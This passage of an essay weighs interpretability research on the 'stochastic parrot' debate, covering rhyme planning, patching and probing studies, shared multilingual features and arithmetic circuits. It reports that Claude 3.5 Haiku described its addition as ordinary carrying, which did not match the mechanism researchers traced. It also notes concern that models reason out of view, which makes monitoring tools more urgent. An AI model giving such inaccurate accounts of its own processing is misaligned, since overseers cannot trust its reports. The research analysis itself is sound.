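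Maar and colleagues ask whether a line on its own leads to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the altered line leads to the new rhyme more often than the original line does, while the first line is still visible and the steering is still on. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass. "Bathed in a golden" clearly makes "light" more likely than chance, but a model under strong steering towards "-ight" might produce a suitable word after almost any wording, which would hide the altered line's advantage. The return of the original rhyme is also ambiguous, because a model that can still see the first line can rhyme with it even if the second line was leading to a different rhyme.

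The positive result also has a weakness. In most of the 23 models, steering worked only at the first line's last word, which may simply change what the model retrieves later. Maar and colleagues' analysis of the Gemma 2 model fits this reading. Two attention heads, which move information between positions, attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they make a real difference only at certain words, usually late in the line. In four couplets, copying these heads' output from a steered run into a normal one reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

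A model could pass Maar and colleagues' test by looking up the rhyme only a few words before the end of the line and then choosing a phrase that leads into it. This is backward planning over a short distance. It doesn't require choosing an ending before starting the line, which Claude appears to do.

### Information at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where models store the rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and compared the information probes could read with the information the models used.

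The probes were trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe at the next token. In Gemma-3, this advantage rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed no clear advantage.

For the patching test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of opening lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activity from one line's run into the other's and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. These are the results for some of the larger models when they patched all layers at once:

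| Model | Patching the first line's last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where patching the best single layer redirected the rhyme in 63% of cases (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Patching the last word worked in this model up to about layer 30, after which its effect fell sharply and the effect at the line break rose. Ma and Rui traced the transfer largely to five attention heads. Patching only the route through those heads redirected 57% of the rhymes, while patching random sets of heads redirected none.

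The other large models had rhyme information at the line break but made almost no use of it, which shows why a successful probe isn't evidence of planning. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than Gemma-3-27B.

Patching has an advantage over strong steering because the inserted activity comes from a real run. But the test used only five pairs of lines, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. It also counted only the final rhyme, so it does not show whether the model shaped the rest of the line to fit that rhyme. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the model might use the information at the line break only when someone has inserted it.

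An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model helps with the last two points. They blocked attention to parts of the first line instead of inserting anything. Gemma-3-27B still planned well when they blocked only the last word or only the line break, but blocking both badly damaged its rhyming. Its lines led most strongly to the intended rhyme when nothing was blocked, so it probably uses both sources in ordinary writing.

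Claude, like Gemma-3-27B, responds to interventions at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the first line's last word, so Claude may also draw on that word when it rhymes. But this cannot explain the whole result, because injecting "green" at the line break produced lines that led up to "green", even though it rhymed with nothing in the opening lines.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

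Explaining single behaviours like this one was part of a larger effort to explain whole networks, and two leading teams have since moved away from that goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the Claude study, described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). He wrote that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully and now favours research likely to help AI safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so tools that directly monitor their internal activity are more urgently needed.

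## The dispute over what the findings refute, 2025 to 2026

Parts of the summary that Anthropic wrote for general readers in March 2025 read like a reply to the parrot description, though the word "parrot" never appears in it. Anthropic called the rhyme result "powerful evidence" that models trained to output one word at a time "may think on much longer horizons". It also described an abstract space, shared between languages, "where meanings exist". The first statement is about mechanism and the second is about meaning, and most of the later dispute is over whether evidence for one is evidence for the other.

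### From the experiments to an argument

Scott Alexander argued against the phrase in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Alexander thinks people who say "just a stochastic parrot" confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, and according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting sensory input. Yet a person doing a sum is neither thinking about reproduction nor predicting anything. Similarly, training a network to predict tokens doesn't mean that it works internally by storing facts about which token tends to follow which.

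Alexander cites another Anthropic study, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, rather than the rhyme or the Dallas case. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents this count on a coiled curve in six dimensions, and it compares the count with the expected line length by rotating such curves. According to Alexander, a separate feature for every possible count would take about a hundred features, and a single rising value would be too imprecise.

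Applied to the rhyme and Dallas results, the argument against the parrot description goes like this:

1. If the parrot description is true of a model, the model chooses each word only from surface patterns in the words before it.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses some words through representations of things the text doesn't yet mention, such as "rabbit" before the line that ends in it, or "Texas" on the way to "Austin".
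3. Such representations are not surface patterns.
4. So the parrot description is false of Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least in these cases.

The experiments support premise 2 well in these cases. Someone could reject premise 3 by counting anything learned from text as a surface pattern, but then the description would cover almost anything a language model did. The argument depends most on premise 1, because it turns a phrase about meaning into a claim about mechanism. The 2021 passage can be read this way because it describes "haphazardly stitching together" linguistic forms. But the same sentence also includes the phrase "without any reference to meaning", and a reader could accept all of Anthropic's results and still agree with that phrase.

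### Metaphor or hypothesis

Bender rejects premise 1 in the May 2026 Medium essay *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, which responds to claims that the description had been disproved. Bender argues that "stochastic parrot" is a metaphor, not an empirical hypothesis, and that the underlying argument is about access to meaning. This reply addresses the general claim of disproof and doesn't depend on any particular explanation of the rhyme or Dallas results.

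Bender held much the same position before those results existed. In an October 2024 interview, which Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) published as *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender says the metaphor was meant to illustrate that text-generating models handle only the form of language. Bender now prefers to think of the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, since actual parrots presumably have inner lives. The word "stochastic" reflects that the output is not a verbatim copy.

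In the same interview, though, Bender says that a model always works with "what's a likely next word", and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". That sounds like more than a metaphor. The swap of Texas for California suggests that "Austin" was not a lucky guess in the ordinary sense. But Bender may mean only that models aren't trained to produce true statements, which the swap doesn't contradict.

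The metaphor defence also weakens the description, because a description that no finding could contradict can't support predictions about what models will fail to do. Critics have based such predictions on the argument behind it. In 2020, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got poor completions, and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. That prediction was wrong regardless of whether language models grasp meaning, because GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers that same year when the prompt included a few worked examples.

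The parrot description would still have a use without the predictions. In the interview, Bender worries that readers will assume a text comes from someone who is accountable for it, and a model that planned every rhyme perfectly would not remove that worry.

Other defenders of the phrase give it more technical content than Bender does. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and critic of AI, calls it "a technical description" aimed at what people can reliably infer about a model's output. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (2026), Guest and a co-author want critics to use the phrase "with mechanistic precision rather than mere rhetorical convenience". In a 2026 essay, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, restricts the phrase to language models and excludes the larger AI systems built around them. Mitchell explains that training associates each piece of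 text with numerical information about the sequences it tends to occur in, and that a model then parrots short spans that are probable continuations.

An account like Mitchell's describes a mechanism, so the experiments can be relevant to it. They suggest it is incomplete rather than false. "Like" was a probable continuation of "His hunger was", but a representation of "rabbit" helped make it probable.

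### One concept in three languages

If the argument is about meaning, the most relevant of Anthropic's experiments is probably one about translation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The attribution graphs showed a largely common route across the three languages, rather than three separate sets of word associations. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt. Of the 27 features the researchers assigned to the common route, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 mattered enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

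Steering let the researchers change the concept and the language separately. When they replaced the size features on "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the early features for one language with those for another, the model answered the same question in the new language.

To test how widely the model shares features across languages, Anthropic's researchers ran it on paragraphs about many topics, together with French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly specific to one language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in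 Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. English still has a special position, since the shared features for largeness often connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages.

This is strong evidence against one version of the claim about mechanism. The English and Chinese prompts share almost no written forms, so whatever the model reuses between them can't be a memorised sequence of words.

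It's harder to infer meaning from this in Bender and Koller's sense, which pairs expressions with communicative intents. The shared feature groups the expressions "small", "petit" and "小" well but doesn't connect them to any intent. The label "smallness" doesn't make that connection either, because it comes from researchers who already knew what the words meant.

The Texas features raise a similar problem because they take part in a step that matches a fact about the world, that Dallas is in Texas. Many people would call a network with a lot of such structure a model of the world. According to the 2021 passage, a language model's text is not grounded in any such model. In a sentence-by-sentence reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that a trained network may contain a model of its own closed world, but thinks that this world reflects how people speak and not how things are. A chatbot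 with access to live data can report whether a train has left, but Salvaggio thinks this changes little about meaning, since the train's position reaches the model as more text.

That last step seems too quick. If the data are live, the chatbot's answer changes when the train moves, so its words have some connection to something outside language. That connection runs entirely through other people's sensors and databases, and whether it is enough for meaning is a philosophical question that circuit tracing on the word "small" can't settle. People who hold Manning's distributional view will say the shared features are already a kind of meaning. For them, Anthropic's phrase "where meanings exist" is a fair summary, but Bender and Koller's definition excludes it from the start.

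Salvaggio is more doubtful about the passage's denial that the text is grounded in a model of the reader's state of mind. Companies use people's ratings to tune their models' answers, and so fit the text to an imagined reader.

### How the model added 36 and 59

Both sides can also find support in one short exchange about arithmetic. Asked for 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths that together produced this answer. One path estimated the size of the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, with the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 leading to features for sums ending in 5.

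The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, and nothing like the procedure the model described.

Opponents of the parrot description can point to the sum 36+59. The model had not simply memorised the answer, and it uses part of the same mechanism in text that looks nothing like arithmetic, where a pattern tied to the surface of sums would not be expected to carry over. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active while the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, and volume 36 belongs to 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9,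 the predicted year changed to 1998.

Defenders of the description can point out that the model explained its arithmetic with the usual account of carrying, which didn't match what it had done. Lindsey and colleagues offer a similar diagnosis, that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations in its training data and learned to do arithmetic separately. Repeating familiar words without reference to what they describe is close to the ordinary meaning of "parroting". Defenders can add that the last-digit path relies on a memorised table, though many people memorise the same one.

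These two uses don't conflict, because they concern different outputs. The model produced the sum by adding and the explanation by imitating how people explain addition. A single answer to whether the model is a parrot would hide this difference.

### How much the word "planning" claims

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. In the 2024 interview, Bender objects to calling a model's errors "hallucinations" because the word implies that the model perceives something. One could object to "planning" on similar grounds. The rhyme result could be described more plainly by saying that activity at the line break raises the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line and of words that lead up to it. This description covers everything the researchers measured without implying that the model thinks about poetry.

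The objection is a good reason to define "planning," but it doesn't make the finding less significant. Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning are already about causes.

Lindsey and colleagues sometimes go beyond that definition. They write that the model is "considering multiple alternatives" and that it uses representations of its goals to select behaviour that serves those goals. The experiments show two candidates active at once, but they don't show the model comparing them, or trying out a line for each and rejecting the worse one. A weaker word than "considering" would therefore be enough to describe the evidence.

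Computer scientists who work on automated planning use "planning" in a more demanding sense. A planner gets a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University argued for years that language models can't do this by themselves. A standard test is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that the best ordinary language model solved about 63% of a set of these puzzles. None of the ordinary models solved more than 5% when the researchers disguised the same puzzles with unrelated words, which suggested that the models relied on familiar wording.

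Those scores are now out of date. In the same paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, already solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. Current models work through software tasks with far more steps than these puzzles require. Kambhampati's criticism has moved towards interpretation. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), by Kambhampati and colleagues, argues that calling the text models write before answering "thinking" misleads people about how the models work.

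The rhyme result is compatible with Kambhampati's older claim. A model can choose an ending and write a single line of verse towards it without searching through possible sequences of actions. o1-preview's scores don't show that a model plans within a single forward pass, because o1-preview could write down intermediate steps and read them back.

Opponents of the parrot description now also argue from achievements, such as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. People found the counterexample with an AI model, and Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026). This evidence differs from circuit tracing because it shows what a system can produce but not which internal steps produced it.
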